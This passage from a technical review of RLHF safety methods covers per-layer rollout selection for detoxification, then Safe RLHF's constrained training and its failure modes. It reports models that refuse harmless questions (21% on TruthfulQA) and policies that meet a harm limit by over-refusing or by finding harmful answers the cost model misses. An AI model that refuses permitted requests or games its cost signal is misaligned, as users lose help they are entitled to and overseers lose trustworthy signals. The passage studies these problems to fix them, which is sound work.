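| One subset for the whole model | the average over any $k$ rollouts | $(n-1)\sigma^2/m$ |
| One subset per layer | the same, chosen separately in each of $P$ layers | $P(n-1)\sigma^2/m$ |
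| Target only | any direction | $d\sigma^2/m$ |

The mini-batch has $n$ rollouts, the target set has $m$ samples, the model has $d$ trainable parameters, and $\sigma^2$ bounds the noise of one target sample in any single direction. Full training is ordinary PPO. Target-only training ignores the training rollouts and follows $\hat g$.

### Bias and variance

A step can miss the true target gradient for two reasons. There may be no allowed direction close to it, which is bias. Noise in $\hat g$ may also lead to the wrong choice among the allowed directions, which is variance. Pingbang Hu and colleagues define the two quantities as

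$$B(U)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{v\in U}\lVert v-g\rVert^2\Big],\qquad V(U)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Pi_U(\hat g-g)\rVert^2$$

where $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part of the noise that lies along differences between allowed directions. The rest of the noise affects every candidate equally, so it cannot change the choice. They then prove that

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u-g\rVert^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{B(U)}+2\sqrt{V(U)}$$

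The typical error of a step is at most the distance to the best allowed direction plus twice the noise that can affect the choice.

Suppose one subset for the whole model has $B=4$ and $V=0.25$, while one subset per layer has $B=1$ and $V=1$. Both limits are 3. With four times as many target samples, $V$ falls to a quarter of its value in each case, and the limits become 2.5 for the shared subset and 2 for the per-layer subsets. Finer selection therefore needs more target data to improve on a shared subset.

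For a fixed $k$, per-layer selection never has more bias than a shared subset. A shared subset is not guaranteed to have less bias than full training, because the average over all rollouts usually doesn't equal the average over any $k$ of them.

Supervised fine-tuning experiments show the trade-off more clearly than the RLHF runs, because the former include target-only training. Pingbang Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with 16 target examples, keeping four of eight candidates at each step. For TyDi QA, where the answer is in a supplied passage, the training pool was a broad mixture of instructions. For Natural Questions, which the model had to answer from memory, the pool was similar trivia questions. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

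| Update | TyDi QA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 4.9 | 12.7 |
| One subset for the whole model | 13.7 | 13.5 |
| One subset per layer | 48.3 | 14.0 |
| Target only | 51.1 | 9.3 |

Sixteen examples are enough to teach a model to copy a short answer from a passage, but not to teach it trivia. Selection made a large difference when the pool was a poor match for the target, and only a small one when the match was good.

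The error bound does not strictly apply to the detoxification runs. They use a simpler selection rule than the projection, and some take the target from the training rollouts, although the proof requires independent target data. The analysis also treats $u$ as the actual change in the parameters, whereas the AdamW optimiser rescales each parameter's step. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same gap between theory and practice for RL-IF.

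### One subset for the model or one per layer

The detoxification runs use inner-product scores, as IIF does, and drop rollouts with negative scores. To select one subset shared by all layers, they sum each rollout's scores over the layers and apply this rule to the total. Per-layer selection applies the rule in each layer separately, so a rollout can be used to train one layer but not another.

Suppose a model has two layers of one parameter each, the target gradient is $(1,1)$, and the mini-batch has two rollouts with gradients $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,0.5)$. Their total scores are 2 and −0.5, so selecting one subset for both layers keeps only the first rollout and moves layer two the wrong way. Selecting separately for each layer keeps the first rollout for layer one, where the scores are 3 and −1, and the second for layer two, where they are −1 and 0.5.

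| Method | Step | Agreement with target | Squared distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | $(1,\,-0.25)$ | 0.75 | 1.56 |
| Shared subset | $(3,\,-1)$ | 2 | 8 |
| Per-layer subsets | $(3,\,0.5)$ | 3.5 | 4.25 |

Per-layer selection agrees best with the target, but full training is closest to it. The sign rule ignores step length, and both filtered steps move layer one three times too far. If the projection allowed a subset of any size in each layer, it would keep both rollouts in layer one and only the second in layer two, giving $(1,0.5)$ at a squared distance of 0.25 from the target. The extra length does harm at the learning rate $1/L$ but hardly matters at a tenth of that rate, where per-layer selection has the highest guaranteed gain.

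Layers in real models rank training examples differently, at least in supervised fine-tuning. Pingbang Hu and colleagues recorded the scores in Llama-3.2-1B and found that one type of matrix in an early block had scores 22 to 38 times larger than those of the next largest type in that block. The shared ranking mostly followed that matrix's ranking. It was almost unrelated to the rankings for the query and key matrices, which help determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. Rescaling the scores so that no layer could dominate recovered only part of the benefit of per-layer selection.

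This explanation may not apply to detoxification, because the dominant matrices were in the model's feed-forward layers, and the detoxification training used adapters only on the query and value matrices of the attention layers.

### The detoxification runs

Pingbang Hu and colleagues compared PPO, IIF, a shared subset and per-layer subsets on GPT-Neo 2.7B with LoRA, using five random seeds and 110 rounds. IIF also dropped every rollout with a negative score, so its filtering was at full strength, unlike in the RINSE comparison. After each round, the policy continued 500 held-out prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and the Danish judge scored the continuations. The other two studies used Wiki-Toxic comments, so their toxicity levels can't be compared with these.

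The experiment varied the target in two ways:

- **Source.** A self-referencing target uses the 256 training rollouts themselves. A held-out target uses 256 fresh rollouts each round, on prompts from a separate set of 1,024.
- **Loss.** The expected-reward target makes each answer more or less likely according to its reward, with no KL penalty or value function. The training-loss target is PPO's own objective, including the value function's error.

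In every case, the method computed the target gradient once per round. Online selection therefore updated the rollouts' gradients at each step but compared them with the same target gradient throughout the round.

The table gives final toxicity with the held-out, expected-reward target, with standard errors. The last column covers both sources of the expected-reward target.

| Method | Final toxicity | Rounds to reach 3% |
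|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.98% ± 0.45 | ended above 3% |
| IIF | 1.71% ± 0.28 | 38–45 |
| Shared subset | 0.84% ± 0.37 | 10–18 |
| Per-layer subsets | 0.68% ± 0.15 | 10–18 |

Most of the final improvement came from selecting rollouts at all, since IIF alone cut toxicity to a quarter of PPO's level. If the runs are treated as independent, final toxicity was about three standard errors below IIF's with per-layer selection and about two below with the shared subset. These two online methods are too close to distinguish. Training converged faster with held-out rollouts than with the self-referencing target, but the shared subset reached about the same final toxicity with either.

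The comparison between IIF and online selection depends on the judge. Under two English classifiers, all three selection methods ended with about a tenth of PPO's toxicity, with no clear difference among the three. The remaining gap under the Danish judge may consist of false alarms, since almost no toxic text is left. The better-supported advantage of online selection is therefore its speed early in training.

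With the training-loss target, the early lead had largely disappeared by the end. The self-referencing online methods finished at 5.3% and 5.2%, or 6.2% and 7.4% with an approximate scoring method that takes less compute, compared with 7.0% for PPO. Yuzheng Hu and colleagues had seen the same pattern with IIF's token-level target, which is nearly the same as the training-loss target. This is probably because choosing rollouts that agree with PPO's objective helps the policy reach the same result sooner, while the expected-reward target changes the result.

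Online selection has an even shorter horizon than IIF. In LunarLander, Liu and colleagues found that scores limited to one round tended to overestimate the long-term value of records from late in an episode. Scoring for a single step could make this worse, although frequent rescoring may also allow bad choices to be corrected. Neither study tested the other's method, so it is unknown whether RINSE or online selection works better for detoxification.

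### Other explanations for the gain

With the expected-reward target, the filter can weaken the KL penalty by removing rollouts through which the penalty restrains the policy. The target leaves out the KL penalty, although the rollouts that remain still train with it. Suppose a polite answer has a high reward, but the policy already gives it a much higher probability than the reference model does. The KL penalty can make its advantage negative, so PPO would make the answer less likely. Because this works against the target, the rollout gets a negative score and the filter drops it.

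The KL penalty was already loose, with a coefficient that started at 0.02 and a controller that adjusted it towards a KL distance of 70. If that distance covers a whole 30-token answer, as is usual in TRL, the policy could give each token it generated about ten times the probability the reference model gave it, on average, before the controller strengthened the penalty. PPO with a weaker penalty might also have become much less toxic, but the study did not include such a run. The difference between the two target losses is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, because the training-loss target also adds the value function and token-level advantages.

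Filtering rollouts can make AdamW take longer steps. The filtered update averages over only the rollouts it keeps, so if one rollout in a mini-batch of four remains, its gradient gets full weight instead of a quarter. AdamW cancels a constant change in gradient size because it divides by a running measure of that size, but it takes longer steps when successive gradients agree. Suppose a parameter's gradient alternates between 3 and −1. The average is 1 and the root mean square is 2.24, so AdamW moves the parameter by about 0.45 of the learning rate per step. If a filter replaces the −1 with 0, the average becomes 1.5 and the root mean square becomes 2.12, so the movement rises to 0.71 of the learning rate.

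Selection can therefore act partly like a higher learning rate. All the methods used PPO's learning rate, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain PPO could have achieved with a higher learning rate. Training skipped the rest of a round's steps when the policy had moved too far from the one that sampled the batch. This limited the change within each round, but not the total drift over 110 rounds.

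Pingbang Hu and colleagues report reward and toxicity for the detoxification runs, but not KL distance, fluency or diversity, so their results don't show whether the text became blander. All the judges would give a good score to a policy that finished every prompt with the same harmless phrase. Liu and colleagues checked fluency and diversity, but only for RINSE and their own baseline.

Training on less data is by itself a less likely explanation. In the supervised experiments, training on random subsets of the same size worked about as well as training on all the data. On TyDi QA, choosing a random subset separately for each layer gave an F1 score of 6.0, compared with 48.3 for choosing each layer's subset by score. The RLHF experiments had no random-selection control.

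A mathematics experiment gives some evidence that online selection helps when a model cannot earn reward by writing bland text. Pingbang Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO, using a program to check the final answers. Per-layer selection reached 63.8% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for both ordinary GRPO and selection of one subset shared across layers. The gain is several times its standard error, and ordinary GRPO needed about 147 rounds to match what per-layer selection achieved in 78. But the gain is much smaller than the tenfold drop in toxicity, which is another reason to check what happened to the detoxified text.

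### Computing costs

Online selection has to score every rollout at every step, so the scoring method matters. The ghost method used by IIF compares each token of a training sequence with each token of a target sequence, and its cost grows with the square of the length. Pingbang Hu and colleagues propose an exact alternative that computes the target gradient first and then applies it to one token at a time:

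$$s_i=\sum_{\tau} b_{i,\tau}^{\top}\,\hat G\,a_{i,\tau}$$

For rollout $i$ and token $\tau$, $a_{i,\tau}$ is the input to a layer, $b_{i,\tau}$ is the gradient at the layer's output, and $\hat G$ is the target gradient for that layer, written as a matrix. A third method compresses all the gradients before comparing them, which takes less compute but is approximate. The table shows scoring times per step for Llama-3.2-3B on one A40 GPU, with eight training sequences and one target sequence.

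| Scoring method | 512 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost | 73 ms | 18,777 ms |
| Token by token | 251 ms | 3,880 ms |
| Compressed | 39 ms | 412 ms |

The ghost method also gets slower as the target set grows, so it is a poor fit for a target of 256 rollouts. The detoxification runs used the token-by-token method, which adds little overhead with LoRA because the adapters are small. Compressed scoring led to similar final toxicity with the expected-reward target, but the online methods then needed 22 to 27 rounds to reach 3%.

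Scoring does not always make the whole step slower, because the update can skip part of the gradient calculation for the rollouts it drops. With eight sequences of 512 tokens and ghost scoring, per-layer selection made a step 20% slower for a 360-million-parameter model and 8% slower for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, but 2% faster for the 3-billion-parameter model. With only two sequences of 1,024 tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model's step took 21% longer. These benchmarks used synthetic text and kept exactly half of each batch, so the timings could differ in an RLHF run.

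Per-layer selection also works better with activation checkpointing, a common way to save memory by recomputing intermediate results. Per-layer selection can finish each layer before moving to the next, whereas choosing a shared subset requires the scores from every layer first. For the smallest model, peak memory with checkpointing was 4.6 GB for ordinary training, 4.9 GB with per-layer selection and 6.5 GB with a shared subset.

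IIF still saves time within each round because it removes rollouts before the update steps begin, whereas online selection has to process every rollout before it can drop any. This halved the length of a round in IIF's original detoxification run. If IIF's rounds were also half as long here, its 38 to 45 rounds would take as much time as 19 to 23 PPO rounds, compared with 10 to 18 rounds of roughly normal length for online selection. Online selection's advantage would then be much smaller in running time than in number of rounds. Pingbang Hu and colleagues give no running times for the detoxification runs.

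### Choices for a new run

The choice of target matters more than the number of subsets. Expected reward worked far better than the training loss, but a team that wants to keep the policy close to the reference model should also try adding the KL penalty to the target. For an assistant, the target should also include helpfulness. Otherwise, the filter may drop rollouts that teach the model to answer harmless requests whenever those rollouts conflict even slightly with lowering toxicity.

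*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025), which selects training prompts for reasoning models, combines several targets by ranking each prompt separately against every validation set and adding up the reciprocals of its ranks. If a team used this rule for toxicity and helpfulness, a prompt ranked first for one and thousandth for the other would score 1.001, while a prompt ranked third for both would score 0.667. The rule favours prompts that rank very high on a single target, so it would not protect helpfulness. Requiring a minimum score on each target would be safer.

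Fresh held-out rollouts are worth generating when answers are short. For a chat model with long answers, generating as many target rollouts as training rollouts would nearly double the most compute-intensive part of a round. The mathematics experiment kept the extra rollouts to an eighth of the training rollouts by refreshing a smaller target every fourth round. Two related methods also take their target from separate validation data. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) keeps PPO episodes with a positive score, and *GradAlign* (2026) keeps the highest-ranked fraction of the candidates.

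A self-referencing target needs fewer resources but is biased, because each rollout contributes to the target used to score it. With the training-loss target and 256 rollouts, a rollout whose gradient has length 10 adds $10^2/256$, or about 0.39, to its own score. It therefore stays in the batch even if its inner product with the rest of the target is −0.3. Excluding each rollout from the target when scoring it would remove this bias.

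The rule for dropping rollouts also affects memory use. A fixed threshold, such as zero, works when a GPU processes a mini-batch in smaller pieces, because it can filter each piece separately. Keeping the best $k$ rollouts requires having all the scores before the update, which usually takes a second pass through the model.

The most useful extra runs are ordinary PPO with a higher learning rate and with a weaker KL penalty. Plotting toxicity against KL distance for these runs and the filtered ones would show whether selection makes the policy less toxic at the same distance from the reference model, or only moves the policy further from it. The plot should also include fluency and diversity.

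## Limiting average harm with a constraint

A constraint limits how harmful the finished model may be on average, which a fixed weight on harm does not. Training adjusts the weight until the policy meets the limit. Dai and colleagues brought this approach to language models with Safe RLHF, and over three rounds of training the share of harmful answers fell from 53% to 2%. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) reran the method on newer models. It again scored well on harmlessness, but one of the models refused 21% of harmless questions.

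### A cost model with a meaningful zero

Annotators in Safe RLHF first mark each answer as safe or unsafe, then rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the two questions made the work easier. Annotators agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

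The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train the cost model $C$, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w\,C(x,y_w))+\log\sigma(s_l\,C(x,y_l))\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer of the pair, and $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual pairwise loss, which leaves the zero point arbitrary. The second term fixes the zero point by pushing the scores of unsafe answers above it and those of safe answers below it.

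### The constrained problem and its multiplier

Ideally, every answer would have a cost below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead, although a safe average can hide unsafe answers:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le\tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the highest average cost allowed. The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem without a constraint by adding a multiplier $\lambda$:

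$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_\theta\;\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]-\tau\big)$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned price for breaking the limit. Training alternates between two updates. The multiplier moves by a step size $\alpha$ times the amount by which the average cost $\bar c$ exceeds the threshold, and never goes below zero:

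$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha(\bar c-\tau)\big)$$

PPO then updates the policy with a combined advantage, $(A_r-\lambda A_c)/(1+\lambda)$, where $A_r$ is the advantage for reward and $A_c$ the advantage for cost. Researchers used this method, called PPO-Lagrangian, on simulated robots before Safe RLHF applied it to text. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the update from growing as the multiplier $\lambda$ rises. Safe RLHF also splits the KL penalty equally between reward and cost, so the penalty's strength stays at $\beta/2$ for any $\lambda$.

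Suppose $\alpha=0.1$, the limit $\tau$ is 0 and the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 1. If three batches have average costs of 2, 1 and −0.5, $\lambda$ goes to 1.2, then 1.3, then 1.25. It rises after the second batch because that batch, though safer than the first, is still above the limit. If one answer is 2.5 points more helpful and 2 points more harmful than another, the more harmful answer has the higher combined score when $\lambda$ is 1.2 and the lower score when $\lambda$ is 1.3. The two answers tie at 1.25.

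The update in Safe RLHF differs slightly. It changes the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps $\lambda$ positive, and uses a moving average of the cost:

$$\ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\lambda(\bar c-\tau)$$

With the same three costs and no moving average, this version gives 1.22, 1.38 and 1.29.

The multiplier also works with GRPO. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot policies, normalises rewards and costs separately within each group before combining them. Suppose a polite answer has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and an abusive one has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1. At $\lambda=1$, subtracting cost from reward before normalising gives 0 and 9, so the abusive answer wins. After separate normalisation the two tie, and any higher multiplier favours the polite one. The scale of the reward model therefore no longer matters, but neither does the size of a difference in cost.

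### When a fixed weight gives the same policy

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that if the multiplier settles at some value, training with that value from the start gives the same policy for convex problems, where every local optimum is also a global one. RLHF with a KL penalty would be convex if training could set the probability of every answer freely. The result also requires Slater's condition, which is that some policy stays strictly below the threshold. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, use the same condition to rewrite constrained training as a game between the policy and the multiplier. In their only test on text, they used a model with 70 million parameters and checked convergence, not safety.

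Even when the right weight exists, it can be hard to set precisely. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with two possible answers. The harmful one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.7, and the harmless one has a reward of 0 and a cost of −0.3. To keep the average cost at or below zero, the policy must give the harmful answer a probability of at most 30%, which is also its probability under the reference model. With a fixed weight $w$ and $\beta=0.05$, the best policy gives the harmful answer odds of $\tfrac{0.3}{0.7}\,e^{(1-w)/\beta}$.

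| Fixed weight | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 76% |
| 1.0 | 30% |
| 1.1 | 5% |

A weight of 1 gives exactly the constrained solution, but a weight that is off by 10% leads to a solution that either far exceeds the harm limit or loses most of the reward.

Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so there may be no fixed penalty weight that works. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this by minimising $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. Any weight below 1 lets $\sin x$ rise to its maximum of 1, whatever the limit, and any weight above 1 drives it to zero. An adaptive multiplier finds the right point in between, but only with damped updates.

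Ramirez and colleagues also trained a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target, but 15 of the same 20 values worked as step sizes for the multiplier. The constrained classifier was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight. A finer search might have found a good weight, but each attempt takes a full training run. They accept that a fixed weight is reasonable when the aim is to discourage harm without setting a definite limit.

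### The Safe RLHF experiment

Dai and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to risky prompts. In each of three rounds, they sampled answers from the latest model, had about 70 annotators label them, trained a new reward model and cost model, and ran constrained PPO. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also wrote prompts to attack the model and added the successful ones to the training data. For example, the first-round model declined to name an ideal murder weapon but then described several. The cost threshold was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

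Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round of training. Dai and colleagues also compared the models' answers in pairs and converted the results to Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players.

| Gain over Alpaca-7B | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +364 | +245 |
| Harmlessness | +238 | +268 |

A lead of 364 points corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons, and a lead of 238 to winning about 80%.

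Every round of Safe RLHF brought new prompts, labels and scoring models, so the fall in harmful answers doesn't show how much the constraint contributed. Comparing it with training on fixed weights is more informative. Dai and colleagues trained with weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and used GPT-4 to compare each result with Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights gave too little harmlessness, and the three highest gave too little helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF still did better than both.

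The grid has no values between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, and the example with two answers shows how much the outcome can change within such a gap. The result is good evidence that a multiplier avoids the need to search for a weight, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight could match it. The evaluation also relied heavily on prompts about harm, and Dai and colleagues give no refusal rate for harmless requests.

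### Reruns on newer models

Liang and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with their own method. For helpfulness and harmlessness separately, they train one model towards the quality and another away from it, then subtract the second model's parameters from the first's. They add the resulting differences, which they call preference vectors, to the starting model. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings, where higher is better.

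| Model | Safe RLHF, helpful | Safe RLHF, harmless | Vectors, helpful | Vectors, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.36 | 7.48 | 5.64 | 7.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.94 | 8.44 | 6.09 | 8.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.40 | 8.47 | 4.97 | 7.36 |

On Mistral-7B, Safe RLHF produced a model that was very harmless but not very helpful. Human raters who ranked answers from four methods found a similar pattern. Safe RLHF won 55% of comparisons on harmlessness but only 32% on helpfulness. Preference vectors won slightly fewer on harmlessness, at 52%, but 78% on helpfulness. The test used only ten sets of ten questions.

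On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that rarely call for a refusal, Safe RLHF refused 21.2% of questions and preference vectors refused 10.1%. The constraint is probably not the main cause, because Reward Soup has no constraint and still refused 18.9%. It trains one PPO model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then averages them. When Liang and colleagues built their preference vectors with PPO instead of DPO, refusals on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 10.1% to 69.8%. Training hard against a learned harm score seems to produce refusals with or without a constraint.

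Safe RLHF had the highest Perspective API toxicity scores of the five methods tested, at 0.065 and 0.069 on the two Llama models. All the scores were low, but they show that a model can do well on a cost covering 14 kinds of harm without producing the least abusive language.

*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reports no benefit from the released Safe RLHF code. The average success rate of attacks went from 37.19% to 37.40%. However, the listed training time is three and a half minutes on four GPUs, while Liang and colleagues trained for 19 hours on eight, so this result is weak evidence about the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that also take images, and reports a better balance of helpfulness and safety than ordinary RLHF.

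### When the multiplier oscillates

The most common failure is easy to spot in the logs: the cost and the multiplier rise and fall repeatedly, with each peak in the multiplier following a peak in the cost. The multiplier keeps growing while the cost is above the threshold, even if the cost is already falling fast. It is therefore highest just as the cost reaches the threshold, and it pushes the cost well below it. The multiplier then falls while the cost stays below the threshold, and the harm returns.

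Li, Ju and Shroff show that this can happen even in a very simple problem. When both sides update at once, every step takes them further from the solution, and with fairly large steps the distance triples in ten steps. The theory behind ordinary multiplier updates guarantees a good result only for the average over all the policies in the run, but a team releases the last policy, which may come from a bad point in an oscillation.

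The ordinary update adds up past errors, which control engineers call integral control. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) added two other terms from control engineering, a proportional term that responds to the current error and a derivative term that responds to how fast the cost is changing. This damped the oscillations on simulated robots. The added terms need tuning because setting either too high can also cause oscillations, according to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023).

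Li, Ju and Shroff use a predictive update, which replaces the current error $g_t$ with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$. In the earlier example, suppose the batch before the first also had a cost of 2. The errors of 2, 1 and −0.5 then become 2, 0 and −2. The multiplier goes to 1.2, 1.2 and 1.0 instead of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.25, so it stops rising as soon as the cost begins to fall.

The experiment used Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The predictive version met the limit, and the ordinary one ended less safe. But the experiment deliberately used large steps to make the ordinary method unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times the one in Safe RLHF, and the multiplier's step was at least twelve times as large. The result shows that prediction helps an unstable run, but smaller steps might have been enough to fix the instability. The same kind of models that guided the training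 also produced the scores, with no outside judge.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to the ratio between the two step sizes as another source of trouble. Lowering the multiplier's step size is the simplest thing to try first. Saving checkpoints also helps, because a team can then release one that meets the limit on held-out prompts, even if the last one doesn't.

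### When the multiplier reacts late

Updating the multiplier more slowly creates the opposite problem. The multiplier is still low, or even falling, when the cost crosses the threshold and harmful answers become more common.

A moving average of the cost adds to the delay. Suppose each new batch counts for 10% of the average, and the cost jumps from −1 to 2. The average stays below zero for the first three batches at the new cost, so with a threshold of zero the multiplier starts rising only at the fourth.

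The logarithmic update in Safe RLHF can respond even more slowly after a long safe period. With a step of 0.1 and an average cost 2 points above the threshold, it takes about 46 updates to raise the multiplier from 0.1 to 1, while the plain version takes five. When the multiplier is already large, the logarithmic update raises it too quickly, and the same step and excess take it from 10 to 74 in one update.

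A minimum value for the multiplier, such as 0.2, would prevent the slow climb, and a maximum would prevent the jump. A higher starting value helps at the beginning of a run. A proportional term responds fastest to a sudden change because it depends on the current error, not the accumulated error.

### When the cost model misjudges new answers

The multiplier only responds to harm that the cost model detects. If the policy finds harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe, the average cost falls and the multiplier falls with it, which weakens the penalty when it should be stronger. The logged reward, cost and multiplier all look normal, so only an independent judge or human labels will show the harm.

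In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly. In the next two rounds, when the data included answers to the new attacks, its accuracy was 84.5% and 85.9%, so it gave about one answer in seven a cost with the wrong sign. The most direct remedy is to retrain the cost model every round, as Dai and colleagues did.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words. The model gave a cost of 0.70, meaning unsafe, to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". It also flagged advice to call a locksmith. Errors like these train the policy to avoid subjects, and even to avoid explaining why it refuses.

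Pandit and colleagues attribute the model's sensitivity to words to the pairwise comparisons. A prompt with $k$ answers has $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels, so they argue that the comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero merely because other answers are safer. That doesn't fit the loss as Dai and colleagues give it, which includes both labels in every pair. When a safe answer's cost is zero, its label pushes the cost down with a strength of 0.5, and a comparison with a safer answer pushes it up with a strength of less than 0.5. The sensitivity is real, but it more likely comes from the training data or from how the model generalises.

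Their remedy is a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, which agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. Dai and colleagues had tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost, but it improved harmlessness much less than their own cost model did. The two studies used different classifiers and training methods, so both kinds of cost would be worth testing before a long training run.

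A cost model can also rank every answer correctly and still get the average wrong. Suppose nine answers have a true cost of −1 and one has a true cost of 20. The average is 1.1, which exceeds a limit of zero. If the cost model gives the bad answer a cost of 5, the order is the same but the average is −0.4, so the limit appears to be met. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) argues that models trained on comparisons tend to make this mistake because they underestimate rare, severe harm.

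Their solution changes the label term for unsafe answers from $-\log\sigma(C)$ to $-\log\sigma(C-\delta)$, so the cost model has to score them well above zero. With $\delta=2$, an unsafe answer with a cost of 1 adds 1.31 to the loss instead of 0.31. They also update the cost model during policy training. Their explanation relies on one accident leading to more, as when a robot hits an obstacle and gets stuck among other obstacles. A single chat answer offers fewer opportunities for this, so the benefit for text could be smaller.

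### Choosing the threshold

A positive cost means that an answer is unsafe, but the average cost has no natural unit and doesn't show how many answers are unsafe. If half the answers cost −1 and half cost +1, the average is zero and 50% of the answers are unsafe. If 90% cost −1 and 10% cost +9, the average is also zero, but only 10% are unsafe. A threshold of −3 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Its meaning can also change between rounds, because each new cost model has its own scale. If the scores double, a threshold of −3 becomes half as strict.

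One solution is to calibrate the threshold on real answers. A team can take several checkpoints with different levels of safety, label a few hundred answers from each by hand, and plot the share of harmful answers against the average cost. If 2% harmful answers corresponds to an average cost of −3.4, a team that accepts 2% can use −3.4 as the threshold until the cost model changes. Another solution is to use a calibrated probability of harm as the cost. The average cost then estimates the share of harmful answers, so a threshold of 0.02 corresponds to 2%.

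The threshold also has to be achievable. The starting model's average cost and the average cost of a policy that refuses everything give a rough range. If those values are 1 and −5, a threshold of −6 is probably unachievable. A multiplier that never stops growing is a sign that the threshold can't be met, as Ramirez and colleagues point out. Tightening the threshold in stages makes it easier to see where helpfulness starts to decline.

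Changing the limit normally requires retraining the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids this by leaving the model's weights unchanged and applying the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

### When refusing is the cheapest way to comply

A cost model trained on harmlessness rankings can give a refusal a lower cost than an ordinary safe answer. The policy can then meet the limit by refusing harmless requests.

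Suppose half the prompts are harmful and the policy already refuses all of them. A refusal has a harm score of −5, and an ordinary answer to a harmless prompt has a score of −2. The average is −3.5, which meets a threshold of −3. To meet a threshold of −4, the policy would also have to refuse a third of the harmless prompts. This would add over-refusal without making any answer safer.

Loosening the threshold is the first thing to try when the multiplier stays high while the reward falls and refusals on a fixed set of harmless prompts rise. If refusals stay high even when the multiplier is close to zero, something else is causing them. The reward model may overrate polite refusals, or the policy may no longer sample anything else.

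Two changes to the cost would remove the incentive, although Dai and colleagues tried neither. Training could apply the cost only to prompts that might lead to harm, so refusing a request for a recipe would no longer lower the average cost. It could also treat every cost below −1 as −1, so a refusal and a clearly safe answer would count the same. The threshold would then have to be above −1.

A team can also limit refusals directly. Li, Ju and Shroff's formulation allows several constraints, each with its own multiplier, so one constraint could cap average harm and another could cap refusals on harmless prompts. If the two limits cannot both be met, both multipliers will keep growing.

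The usual remedy in other kinds of safety training is to add harmless prompts that look alarming, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, with helpful answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) calls this the most straightforward approach, but finds that existing methods still tend to trade safety against helpfulness. In constrained RLHF, such prompts belong in the cost model's training data as well as the policy's. Otherwise, the cost model may keep flagging good answers to them, and the multiplier will discourage the helpful behaviour the prompts are meant to teach.

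## Constraints on single answers, with confidence levels or without a changing multiplier

A policy can meet a limit on average harm and still give many harmful answers. Suppose nine answers each have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 8. The average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero, although one answer in ten is harmful. If every cost below zero counts as zero, the average is 0.8, which exceeds the limit.

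Real models have the same problem. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) trained a model whose average cost of −0.58 met the limit of zero, but the costs of its answers had a spread of 16.70. If that spread is a standard deviation and the costs were roughly normally distributed, about 49% of the answers exceeded the limit.

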